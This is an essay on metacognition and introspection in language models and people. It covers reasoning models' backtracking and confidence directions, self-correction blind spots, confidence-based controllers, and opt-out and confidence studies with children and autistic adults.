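Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love, noted the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH". The model didn't always answer correctly, and Comșa and Shanahan use the examples to clarify a concept, not to measure an ability. When it succeeds, the temperature affects the text's style, and the model's reasoning about that style leads to its report. This is close to how Carruthers thinks people know their own minds.

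The philosopher Daria Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that lightweight notions like this one miss what is distinctive about introspection. Her targets include a related definition by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, on which a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Zakharova points out that human bodies monitor and regulate themselves through sweating and the immune system without introspection. She also imagines a smart heating system that nobody would say introspects, even though its thermostats track the temperature in each room, exchange readings, adjust the heating to the owner's sleep, and send updates to a phone.

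Kammerer and Frankish could reply that the states of a heating system aren't mental. Zakharova answers that their definition doesn't require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so the same mechanism could count as introspection in one system and not in another. She adds that if the heating system's states happened to match a person's mental states closely, that person could "introspect" by checking the system's readouts.

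Comșa and Shanahan's definition can handle the readouts, because it requires a causal link and a match alone isn't one. But suppose a watch displays a racing pulse caused by anxiety, and its wearer looks at it and says "I'm anxious". Her state has caused an accurate report, yet she learned about it from the watch. A printer that displays "toner low" also meets the bare definition. Comșa and Shanahan can answer that they defined introspection for language models, where the difficulty is telling accurate reports from imitated ones, and the definition does separate the elephant poem from the temperature guess. As a general account of introspection, though, it is much too broad.

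Kammerer and Frankish offer a stricter rule, on which a scientist does not introspect when she applies a theory to her own behaviour or brain scans. This rule would exclude the readouts, but, as Zakharova notes, it would probably also exclude the temperature guess, because the model is applying a theory to its own text.

Zakharova makes this point with another comparison. Someone who rereads a muddled paragraph might conclude that its writer was anxious, and could do so equally well if someone else had written it. But someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is her. Zakharova thinks introspection must be immune to confusing oneself with somebody else in this way, and the temperature guess isn't, because the text could have come from any model. She suggests testing whether a model judges the temperature of its own text better than that of another model's text.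 She also argues that language models have no lasting subject to do the introspecting. The network that stops at 0.9 can't confuse its own probabilities with another network's, because it is wired only to its own, but it doesn't make judgments about itself either.

Proust has a better reply to the point about identical mechanisms. Because she defines metacognition by its function, she can accept that one loop is metacognitive and another with the same structure isn't. A rule that stops a process at 0.9 could control a classifier or the filling of a bathtub, but it would assess the quality of information only in the classifier. The temperature guess doesn't meet her standard, because the model reports a setting and doesn't use the report. It would come closer if the model noticed that its text was erratic and rechecked its arithmetic. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded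 and Effective Self-Governance* sets a similar condition for generative AI, counting monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use the result for later evaluation or control. It explicitly doesn't require conscious introspection.

### What each reply costs

If metacognition has to work through conscious feelings, we can't tell whether a network has it until we know whether the network is conscious, and experiments on abstaining or delegating won't show that. The appeal to levels makes the answer depend on what counts as an agent, which is clear for a monkey but often not for a network.

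The criteria of informational goals and a separate evaluator don't involve consciousness. A researcher can investigate both in a network by changing the signal and checking whether the network then stops earlier, declines a question or looks for more evidence. But by these criteria, a photo-sorting network with a one-line stopping rule may have a little metacognition. Proust could avoid this by requiring the system to learn its standards and keep revising them, but that would exclude only the simplest version of the network. To exclude the version whose threshold rises after errors, she would have to appeal to agency or feelings.

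## Backtracking, self-checking and adaptive effort in reasoning models

The photo-sorting network stops when a number passes a threshold that an engineer chose. A reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, usually has no such rule. It stops when it writes the marker that ends its reasoning, and until then it may check its work in writing. Asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, it might add 33 multiples of 3 to 20 multiples of 5, get 53, and then write "Wait, I counted 15 twice". It might then subtract the 6 multiples of 15 to get 47, check the method on a smaller range, and answer.

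A teacher would call backtracking and self-checking good metacognition in a student, but with a model we have to ask what it monitors when it writes "wait", and whether the result changes what it does next.

### How training produces the habit

Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on final answers. The model writes many chains for each problem, a program compares the final answers with the known solution, and training makes the successful chains more likely. Suppose the model backtracks in 20 of 100 chains and gets 14 of those right, and gets 40 of the other 80 right. In a simplified version of the training, the model learns to imitate only the 54 successful chains. Since 14 of them contain backtracking, the share of chains with backtracking rises from 20 to 26 percent. If the success rates stay the same, another round raises it to 33 percent.

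The reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't indicate when the model was unsure. Training could still connect backtracking to an internal signal of doubt, because going back helps most when the first attempt was wrong. But it could also make the model backtrack more on every question, since checking a correct answer to an easy question usually does no harm and isn't penalized if the reward ignores length. Yax and colleagues, by contrast, trained their probe to predict the network's own accuracy.

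Developers also make reasoning models by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate chains written by a reasoning model. Those chains contain a lot of self-correction. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in data used to train models after pretraining. In five ordinary data sets, the median example contained none. In two sets of chains written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

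A model that learns to backtrack may build on something it already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. They ran the same reasoning chains through both and looked for an activation direction that distinguished the moments about 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect. The direction doesn't directly promote the word "wait", so it seems to stand for something more abstract that the base model already represented and that training connected to backtracking.

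The evidence that this direction represents doubt is weak. The direction is active through much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. Ward and colleagues suspect that they found one of several triggers, and they studied only one pair of models.

### Checking the same answer again

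Much of the checking doesn't change the model's answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled version of Qwen, three open models with about 32 billion parameters each. They marked every *answer proposal*, a sentence in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Across five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the models proposed only one distinct answer in 84 to 89 percent of their reasoning chains, and they proposed it about five to nine times on average.

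A check that confirms the answer can still be monitoring, as when a pilot goes through a checklist and finds nothing wrong. But one would expect a confirmed answer to make further checks less likely, and the models often checked again. When a model proposed an answer partway through its chain of thought, the next word was "wait", "but" or something similar at least half the time.

Words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's output are a poor guide to whether its answer is wrong. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), counting such expressions in the output of the small model Qwen3-8B separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.807. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers controlled for output length, the AUC fell to 0.474. Longer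 outputs contain more of these words and are more often wrong, and the words gave no further information about correctness. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that reflection can reinforce a reasoning model's errors.

### What the activations contain

The activations are more informative. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the chains of thought of six open reasoning models into stretches that each ended in an intermediate answer. They labelled each answer right or wrong and trained a small probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of the stretch. On new problems of the same kind, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the best model on competition mathematics. The probe did much worse on a version of Llama without reasoning training, so learning to write long chains probably strengthened the signal.

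On one set of mathematics problems, the probe reached 79 percent accuracy, but about 77 percent of the distilled Llama model's intermediate answers were right, so calling every answer right would have done nearly as well. The AUC of 0.84 is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the probe detects errors in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues pooled answers to different problems, so a probe that merely recognised easy problems would also do better than chance. To isolate the state of the reasoning, they would have to compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. A probe trained on school mathematics had an AUC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

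Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model, much as the 0.9 rule stops the photo-sorting network. With a threshold of 0.9, the distilled Llama model kept its accuracy of 88.6 percent and wrote 19 percent fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by 24 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was clearly worse. The model's activations therefore contained information that could have been used to decide when to stop, yet the model often continued. It may still use some of that information and check too much.

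### Confidence and the decision to stop

Cheng and colleagues tested whether confidence affects stopping by steering models' activations. At each answer proposal, they added a sentence in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings as a *confidence direction*. They computed a *commitment direction* in the same way, from the difference between final proposals, after which the model stopped, and earlier ones, after which it continued. They then steered each model along one direction at a time at the end of a proposal.

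| Model | Change in probability of a backtracking word: confidence direction | The same: commitment direction | Change in rated confidence (0–9): confidence direction | The same: commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Distilled Qwen | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Each figure is the difference between the results of steering up and steering down. Steering along the confidence direction changed both the rating and the tendency to backtrack. Steering along the commitment direction changed the tendency to backtrack about as much but had little effect on the rating. The two directions are almost perpendicular. When the researchers translated them into vocabulary, the confidence direction in Olmo corresponded to words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, and the commitment direction to "but"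 and "however". The simplest explanation is that confidence acts earlier and influences several outputs, while the commitment direction lies close to the choice of the next word.

The effect lasts over long stretches of text. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering towards confidence from a proposal in the middle of a chain, the models wrote on average 1,323 fewer tokens and 4.18 fewer proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Steering towards doubt added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. In one competition problem, Olmo proposed the correct answer, 107, and then wrote that "since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller". With steering towards confidence, it settled on 107 and stopped. But steering this way from the beginning of the chain lowered Olmo's accuracy on competition problems from 80.8 to 75.8 percent, so some of the doubts were useful.

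Cheng and colleagues caution that steering may make a model use the confidence direction more strongly than it normally does. Without steering, the correlation between the reading along that direction and whether a proposal was final was 0.49 in Olmo, 0.64 in Qwen 3 and zero in the distilled model. Olmo and Qwen 3 had undergone reinforcement learning on checkable answers, whereas the distilled model had learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning may therefore connect confidence to stopping in a way that imitation doesn't, though three models are too few to establish that. Models also sometimes stop without confidence, after writing about how much time they have spent.

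### The same error in two places

Another way to study checking is to insert an error and see whether the model corrects it. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. The errors ranged from wrong sums to faulty steps in longer solutions. The *blind spot* is 1 minus the ratio of the model's success rate on errors in its own reply to its success rate on errors in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 28 percent of the time when the error is in its own reply and 80 percent of the time when it is in the user's message has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 0.65.

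Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, and their average blind spot was 64.5 percent. Two closed models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 percent. The models had the knowledge to correct the error, because they did so when it was in the user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

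The tested models had not made these errors. Tsui inserted them and varied only the markers showing who was speaking, so the result differs from the human tendency to notice other people's mistakes more easily than one's own, though it looks similar. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) tries to explain why generating a token suppresses the ability to detect its error, but Tsui's design cannot show that it does. Tsui limits the claim to the role in the conversation.

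He attributes the effect to training data, in which assistants rarely correct themselves. Training models on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76 percent. In two small models he also found an activation direction for the conversational role, and steering along it at the point of the error made the models correct themselves more often. This kind of blind spot is a learned habit of continuing a reply the way assistants usually do.

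Someone who reads "1 + 1 is 3. Wait," expects a correction, and a model trained to continue text has learned to expect one too. Here the experimenter wrote "Wait", so the model's own monitoring can't have produced it, yet the check that followed worked. A good check is therefore no evidence that the model had noticed anything before the check began. Several reasoning models do write such a word themselves when they continue from an inserted error, but they too are responding to text they didn't write.

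The blind spot also matters less in practice than one would expect from the 64.5 percent figure. Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, and may not have known enough to catch the rest.

### Confidence that does not set the effort

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked whether models spend more effort on problems they are less sure of. They gave nine models 100 problems, some in text, others in code or with images. Before solving each problem, and without doing any calculation, the model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt that it knew the answer. Afterwards it rated how likely its answer was to be right. They call the first rating a feeling of knowing, as Hart did, and the second a judgment of learning, a term psychologists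 normally use for a prediction of later recall.

To pass, a model needed an AUC of at least 0.60 and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of at most 0.15. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed for both ratings and for a combination of the two. Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Gemma 4 had almost no usable signal before solving and a weak one afterwards. The other six could rank their answers but were badly calibrated. GPT-OSS, for example, had an AUC of 0.87 after solving but a gap of 0.41. Some of these figures are based on very few correct answers. Trinity, for example, solved only 4 of the 100 problems.

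Cao and colleagues then sorted each model's problems into low, medium and high confidence and compared the lengths of its reasoning chains. If confidence determined effort, the low-confidence problems should have had the longest chains. The three Claude models often wrote less when they were confident, but several open models wrote more, and no model consistently reasoned longer when its confidence was low.

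The paper's title states a stronger conclusion than this result supports. Length is a crude measure of control, because a model can be confident about a problem that still takes many steps, such as a long multiplication. It can also be sure that it will fail, in which case spending more tokens wouldn't help. The result is compatible with what Cheng and colleagues found, because confidence could determine how often a model rechecks an answer without determining the length of the whole chain.

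Cao and colleagues built an external controller for Sonnet 4.6 that uses these ratings. The controller is a small classifier trained on the 100 problems to recognize which pairs of ratings tend to accompany correct answers. After each attempt, it either accepts the answer or has the model try again. On a new attempt, the model sees the earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons given for the ratings, but not the earlier reasoning, because that reasoning might lead it to repeat a mistake. Finally, a separate run of the model chooses among the attempts without seeing the ratings. The results on 1,859 new problems were as follows.

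| Method | Average attempts | Cost per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 | $0.29 | 48.3% |
| Adding "Wait" to lengthen the chain | 1.0 | $0.67 | 51.5% |
| Critique and revision | 1.5 | $0.45 | 52.4% |
| Four independent attempts, then a choice | 4.0 | $1.42 | 53.7% |
| Controller using the ratings | 2.4 | $0.78 | 56.9% |

The improvement came from problems on which the model had low confidence after its first attempt. Accuracy on these rose from 16 to 42 percent, while accuracy on high-confidence problems fell slightly, from 67 to 64 percent.

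It isn't clear how much of this is due to the ratings. In a smaller test on 100 problems, a single attempt scored 44.0 percent, the controller 47.0, and a version that retried at random with the same number of attempts 45.7. The 1.3-point difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful on 100 problems. The ratings did help to decide which answers to keep. When the controller stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent for random stopping. But retrying the other problems produced few additional correct answers.

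The ratings also varied little between attempts at the same problem, with a typical spread of 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 across problems. Cao and colleagues therefore use them to choose which problems to retry and hide them when choosing between attempts. This pattern makes the ratings hard to interpret as evidence of metacognition. Perner would expect them to vary mainly with the problem if the model were judging how hard the problem is, but the attempts may also have gone equally well or badly.

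*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes a second external controller, a small trained model that supervises a larger reasoning model whose weights stay fixed. The controller is rewarded for efficiency as well as correct answers. It also works with reasoning models it wasn't trained with, so whatever it monitors can't be specific to one network. Both systems fit Nelson and Narens's diagram neatly, but in each an engineer has placed the meta-level outside the reasoning model.

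### Swapping the chain

A person who checks her own written work remembers something of how she produced it, including doubts she never wrote down, but a language model has only the text. The software usually stores the activations from earlier tokens to save time, but the network would compute the same ones again from the same text. If a researcher pasted a model's chain of thought back in word for word, the model would continue with the same probabilities as if it had never stopped. Checking the chain may therefore be ordinary first-order reading, like finding a mistake in somebody else's arithmetic.

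Yet the activations contain more information than the text. Suppose the model's probability was split between 47 and 53 when it wrote "47". The text contains only "47", but the activations just before it still reflect the split, and later steps can draw on them. If another model had written the "47", the activations of the model reading it would reflect how unsure the reader would have been at that point, which may be quite different from how unsure the writer was.

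This suggests a substitution test. We could collect chains from two reasoning models, A and B, up to the first proposed answer, then have A continue from its own chains and from B's and count how often it backtracks. Suppose that with its own chains, A backtracks after 60 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. If the rates are about the same with B's chains, A's checking doesn't depend on anything specific to its own chains. If A instead backtracks after 40 percent of both, it can no longer tell which answers to recheck, and its checking probably depended on cues found only in its own chains.

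A finds its own mistakes plausible, so it may spot B's more easily by reading and backtrack more accurately after the swap. The researcher should therefore match the chains for how probable A finds each step, and remove hedges such as "perhaps", which A could respond to in anyone's writing. Even then, equal accuracy on both chains wouldn't show that A relies on the text alone, because it could be using its own activations to judge both.

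Swapping the reader also helps. A third model, C, of about the same skill, could continue from A's chain. If C backtracks at the same points as A, the text is enough to explain A's checks. If A backtracks where its own probabilities had been split, and C does not, A is using information about its own processing that C can't get from the text.

Two studies tried part of the test without swapping whole chains. Tsui changed the apparent speaker and kept the words, while Cheng and colleagues changed the words of a proposal in one condition and the activations in another. Rewriting a final proposal as a hedged guess raised the probability of a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points, so the models respond to how sure their text sounds. Rewriting a mid-chain proposal to sound confident hardly reduced backtracking, while steering the activations at its last token reduced it by about 48 to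 71 points. However, adding another confident sentence made the models finish sooner more often than steering did. The models' reading of their own text therefore accounts for some of their control over their reasoning, but the steering result shows that a change in internal state can lead to a different decision even when the words stay the same.

### Doubt, reading and effort

The confidence direction would fit Proust's account best. It varies with the model's assessment of its answer and affects whether the model continues, and continuing serves to get the answer right. Needless checks don't count against her account, since people also go back to see whether they have locked the door. She would want to know whether the signal comes from how the reasoning went or from the kind of problem, and Olmo's remark about Olympiad problems seems to reflect learning about stimuli. The decision to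 look again could count as procedural metacognition, but the check itself is different. Noticing that 15 was counted twice means evaluating the content of the work, which on her account isn't monitoring by cues.

On Shea's account of inference, the signal is naturally interpreted as something like a feeling that a step is reliable, except that it isn't felt. A probe like the one Zhang and colleagues trained doesn't establish what the signal is for, but reinforcement learning could give it a function. Suppose a low signal made the model backtrack, and backtracking earned reward when the answer was wrong. Training would then have kept the link between the signal and backtracking because the signal tracked how reliable the answer was. In that case, a low signal after a right answer would be an error about the model's own reasoning. Langland-Hassan could accept all this but describe it as the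 model finding a question hard.

Carruthers would treat most backtracking as executive control. The model has learned sentences like "Wait, I counted 15 twice" from people, and the correction that follows is about numbers, even though the sentence sounds like a thought about thinking. As in his account of curiosity, "wait" can introduce a question about the world, here *whether the total is 53*. The confidence direction is compatible with this view, since it could represent confidence that the total is 53, which is about the total.

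Effort is the one point Carruthers might concede, because he and Williams accept that a creature represents its own state when it weighs its mental effort against a reward. A model that stops because it has already spent a long time seems to do this. But a standard network does the same amount of computing for every token, so the effort it could weigh is mostly the length of its chain of thought. It can get that from the text, as a writer can see how many pages she has filled. And if the reward ignores length, training gives the model little reason to represent effort at all.

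In a better test, researchers could tell a reasoning model how many points it gains for a right answer and loses for every thousand tokens it uses, and vary both amounts. They would look for a signal that rises as the model uses up its capacity, then raise that signal by steering while keeping the text the same. If the model then stopped sooner when the reward was small but carried on when it was large, it would be weighing effort against reward in the way Carruthers requires. The confidence direction doesn't pass this test as it stands, because it varies with how sure the model is of an answer, not with how much effort the answer took.

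## Do control and report come apart in people?

In reasoning models, steering along one activation direction changed both how often the models backtracked and how confident they rated themselves, while steering along another mostly changed the backtracking. People can also act on their uncertainty and report it, and it is disputed whether they use one capacity for both. If they do, a monkey that declines a hard trial has an early form of the capacity a person uses to say "I'm not sure". If they use two, the monkey's success is weak evidence about how people report uncertainty.

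### Children who skip questions but can't rate their answers

In verbal tests, three-year-olds can't reliably report what they know or how uncertain they are. Yet in Balcomb and Gerken's 2008 opt-out task, the questions they skipped were mostly ones whose answers they didn't remember. Balcomb and Gerken suggested that items the children could remember felt different from items they couldn't, and that a child accepted a question when the feeling was strong enough. This explanation doesn't require the child to understand what memory is.

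Proust describes three later studies, two of which she co-authored. In 2014, Bernard, Proust and Clément let three-year-olds accept or skip trials in a visual task. They also gave the children false-belief tests, in which a child might see one puppet hide a sweet and another move it, and then have to say where the first puppet will look. The children skipped trials adaptively without any training in talking about uncertainty, and their success at this was unrelated to their false-belief scores. The missing correlation is weak evidence, because most three-year-olds fail false-belief tests and their scores therefore vary little. The children's ability to skip the right trials at such a young age matters more.

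Paulus, Proust and Sodian (2013) measured two signs of confidence on the same trials. Children of three and a half learned which object went with each animal, then picked an animal's object from four options. After each answer they rated their confidence on a scale of five smileys, while the researchers recorded where the children looked. The ratings were no higher for pairs the children remembered than for pairs they didn't. But the children looked longer at the high-confidence smileys when they had answered correctly.

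Some internal state in these children varied with their accuracy, but their ratings didn't reflect it. The gaze result doesn't show that the children took this state to be about their memory. A child who has answered easily may simply be pleased and therefore prefer to look at happy faces.

Lyons and Ghetti (2013) studied children aged three to five and reached a different conclusion. The children's skipping and their verbal confidence reports followed parallel patterns. Lyons and Ghetti took this to support their view that metacognition requires attributing states to oneself. But they had first taught the children which words went with their feelings of uncertainty, and Proust thinks this training may explain the match.

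The training is also evidence against a complete separation of control and report. It is hard to teach someone a word for a difference she can't detect, so if three-year-olds can learn when to say "not sure", they probably have a signal they can use in a report. The similar patterns in skipping questions and saying "not sure" don't prove this, because a child could do both just because the picture looked hard.

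### An experiment with autistic adults

Carruthers predicted that people with impaired mindreading, if their attention and working memory are intact, will opt out normally but judge their own uncertainty less accurately. In his 2014 comment, he suggested testing this on people with autism or schizophrenia. As far as he knew, nobody had done so.

Other philosophers expected autistic people to know their own minds as well as anyone. Alvin Goldman thinks people know their own minds by introspection and understand others by imagining themselves in their place. He attributed the difficulty in autism to a problem with imagination, so he expected no difficulty with introspection. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich expected autistic people to know their own minds because they think separate systems handle one's own mind and other people's.

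Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, compared 21 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex ratio and IQ. The participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two patches had more dots. In the opt-out task, a right answer earned 10 pence, a wrong one lost 10 pence, and clicking a red arrow moved on to the next trial at no cost. The confidence task had no arrow, and after each answer the participants clicked "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?" A "yes" won 10 pence if the answer was right and lost 10 pence if it was wrong, while a "no" won and lost nothing. Everyone did the opt-out task first, so that the confidence question wouldn't suggest a strategy for the opt-out task.

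Both groups got 69 to 72 percent right in both tasks. Both declined trials that were harder on average than the ones they accepted, and the difference in how well they did this was small and not statistically reliable. On the confidence task, the autistic group's gamma was 0.67 standard deviations lower. Across all 43 people, the correlation between doing well on one task and doing well on the other was 0.12.

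The participants also took two tests of mindreading. In one, they chose the word that best described the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. In the other, they described short films of two triangles that moved as if, for example, one were deceiving the other. The autistic group scored lower on both. The combined score correlated at 0.38 with accuracy on the confidence task and at only 0.09 with opting out.

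This is the pattern Carruthers predicted, but the correlation of 0.12 is less informative than it looks. With two options and these pay-offs, a blind guess earns as much on average as declining, so the participants had little reason to use the arrow. The autistic adults used it on 6 percent of trials and the others on 13 percent, which is about four and eight trials out of 60. A score based on so few trials contains a lot of chance, and chance hides correlations. Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.5 and each test has a reliability of 0.4, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The expected correlation between the scores is then

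0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.2.

The sample of 43 is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the measured correlation of 0.12 runs from about −0.19 to 0.41. That range includes the 0.38 correlation between mindreading and the confidence task, which Nicholson and colleagues take as a sign that the two share a system.

### Placing a bet and answering a question

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, made the two tasks more alike. They tested 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents, aged about 13 on average. Participants judged which of two patches was a lighter blue or had more pixels, then bet on their answer by choosing a triangle or a circle. If they chose the triangle, they won 30 points for a right answer and lost 30 for a wrong one. If they chose the circle, they won or lost 10. In the confidence task, "yes" had the same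 pay-offs as the triangle and "no" the same as the circle.

The researchers also gave these tasks to 160 students, 40 in each of four conditions. Half did their task alone. The other half listened to short spoken phrases at the same time and chose the word for what the speaker was feeling or thinking, which should occupy the capacity for mindreading. The table gives the average monitoring efficiency, meta-d′/d′, in each condition.

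| Participants | Betting | "Are you confident?" |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and adolescents | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Non-autistic children and adolescents | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Students doing one task | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Students also judging speakers' states of mind | 1.08 | 0.02 |

The differences in the betting column are not statistically reliable, but those in the right-hand column are. Among the children and adolescents, the correlation between the two tasks was −0.001. Two further groups of 31 adults did the confidence task while judging only whether each speaker was male or female, and their efficiency was not reliably lower than that of students doing the confidence task alone. This suggests that mindreading interferes with confidence reports more than other tasks do, but Nicholson and colleagues accept that judging feelings may simply be harder than judging sex. The fall in efficiency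 from 1.52 to 0.02 also exaggerates the effect, because the ratio varies widely when d′ is small for some people. Average meta-d′ fell only from 1.76 to 1.13.

The pay-offs cause a problem here too. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the triangle earns 60*p* − 30 points on average and the circle 20*p* − 10, so the triangle is better whenever *p* is above one half. With two patches to choose from, a player who wants the most points should pick the triangle unless she realises she has made a mistake. A player who picks the circle after a hard choice may just dislike risk. Kornell's monkeys, by contrast, had reason to bet low, because their low-confidence symbol brought a small reward even after a wrong answer.

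Answering "no" also loses points on average, but many people will answer a direct question honestly even if it loses them a few points. The betting task may therefore have measured attitudes to risk while the confidence task measured confidence. This would fit Carruthers's view that opting out and betting are about risk anyway. Proust can reply that the bets are then weak evidence of how well people monitor themselves.

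### Mixed results on autism

Later work makes it less clear that autistic people judge their own uncertainty poorly. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* (Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 autistic people aged 16 to 35 with 33 matched non-autistic people. In a mental rotation task, participants judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The autistic group made more mistakes, but their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently.

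Ordin and colleagues also report that *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) found a very moderate reduction in metacognitive accuracy among autistic children and an almost negligible one among autistic adults. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* cites evidence that autistic adults predict their own learning as accurately as other people do, but are worse at telling whether they saw something or only imagined it.

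These findings weaken Carruthers's claim that people know their own minds through self-directed mindreading more than they weaken his account of opting out. He could say that autistic adults learn other ways of judging their confidence, a possibility that Nicholson and colleagues left open in 2019. But if autistic people can do well on confidence tasks that way, their results are weak evidence about how other people judge their confidence.

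### Why both sides claim the result

Proust expected opting out and reporting to dissociate, because on her view only reporting requires concepts of mental states. She therefore takes the studies of children as evidence for two kinds of metacognition.

Carruthers and Williams take the results with autistic adults as evidence that opting out involves no metacognition. They reason that if a monitoring signal guides opting out, it should also feed into confidence reports, even if the signal is nonconceptual. People who are good at one should then be good at the other. They concede that the results are also compatible with two wholly separate metacognitive capacities, but they see little reason to believe that both exist. They add that anyone who does believe this has to give up the claim that the monkeys' ability is a first step towards human self-awareness.

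If people's performance on the two tasks were uncorrelated, this would count most against Smith and Couchman, because they treat opting out in monkeys as an early form of what people do. It would also count against Langland-Hassan, who thinks people learn that they don't know something by finding a question hard. It would count less against Proust, but she follows Koriat in holding that people use their concepts partly to interpret their feelings, so she should expect some correlation, though not a strong one.

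But a correlation across people is not a good test of any of these views. Suppose quiz players all have an equally accurate feeling of uncertainty, and use it both to skip questions and to rate their answers. They differ in how much they mind losing points, which affects their skipping, and in how sure they must be before they call themselves confident, which affects their ratings. Their scores for skipping and rating could then be uncorrelated, even though the same signal drives both.

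A better experiment would change the signal and measure both bets and verbal ratings. Researchers could vary the contrast of the pictures, which changed how much Ferrigno's monkeys bet but not how often they were right. If people's bets and ratings shifted together from trial to trial, the two would probably share a signal. The work on Llama-3.3-70B took this approach and found that the same directions were related to both the model's stated confidence and whether it delegated.

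Even a clear result would leave the two sides disagreeing about whether to call the signal metacognitive. Nicholson and colleagues explain betting by fluency. On their account, an easy judgment feels good, and people in a good mood take more risks, so they bet high. This is very close to Proust's sequence of cue, feeling and decision, but Nicholson and colleagues count ease as metacognitive only if the person is aware that the processing was easy.

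### Telling other people how sure you are

Even if people can act on uncertainty they can't report, being able to report it may still be useful because other people can use the reports. Nicholas Shea, Cecilia Heyes and colleagues argued in 2014 that explicit metacognition helps people jointly control what they do. A feeling of doubt can stop me from answering, but it can't help you decide whether to trust my answer until I express it in a way you understand.

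A small calculation shows how much this can be worth. Suppose two hikers have to choose between paths at a series of forks. At half of the forks, a hiker recognises the way and is right 95 percent of the time, and at the other half he is guessing. Each of them is therefore right at 72.5 percent of the forks. If they recognise forks independently and follow whoever is surer, they go wrong more than 5 percent of the time only when neither recognises the fork, which happens at a quarter of them. Together they choose correctly at

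0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50% = 83.75%

of the forks. If one hiker always claims to be sure, and they toss a coin whenever both do, this falls to about 78 percent. The benefit depends on both of them using "sure" in roughly the same way.

People have to learn that shared use from one another. Heyes and colleagues proposed in 2020 that explicit metacognition has a cultural origin and helps people choose whom to learn from. For example, a father who sees his daughter hesitate over a puzzle might say "You're not sure, are you?", and over time she learns to connect the words with the feeling. Lyons and Ghetti's training did something similar in a short time.

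In *A new perspective on the relationship between metacognition and social cognition*, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki (2021) argues that such concepts also change the people who use them. He thinks we attribute mental states to regulate one another as well as to describe minds accurately. If a colleague says she is certain that a train leaves at nine and it doesn't, she will have to explain herself, so next time she may check first. She then becomes a better thinker and easier to predict. Zawidzki compares this with learning chess, which makes you better at understanding other players and easier for them to understand.

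Zawidzki holds that people can master these concepts only because they already have procedural metacognition. This gives Proust an account of why a second kind of metacognition would develop on top of the first. Carruthers could accept much of this too, because he thinks mindreading evolved for social purposes before people turned it on themselves. But he expects the ability to judge one's own confidence to depend on mindreading, whereas on the cultural view it should depend on practice in comparing confidence with others. Researchers could test these two views by having pairs of people make joint decisions with feedback for several weeks and checking whether their confidence reports improved while their mindreading scores stayed the same.

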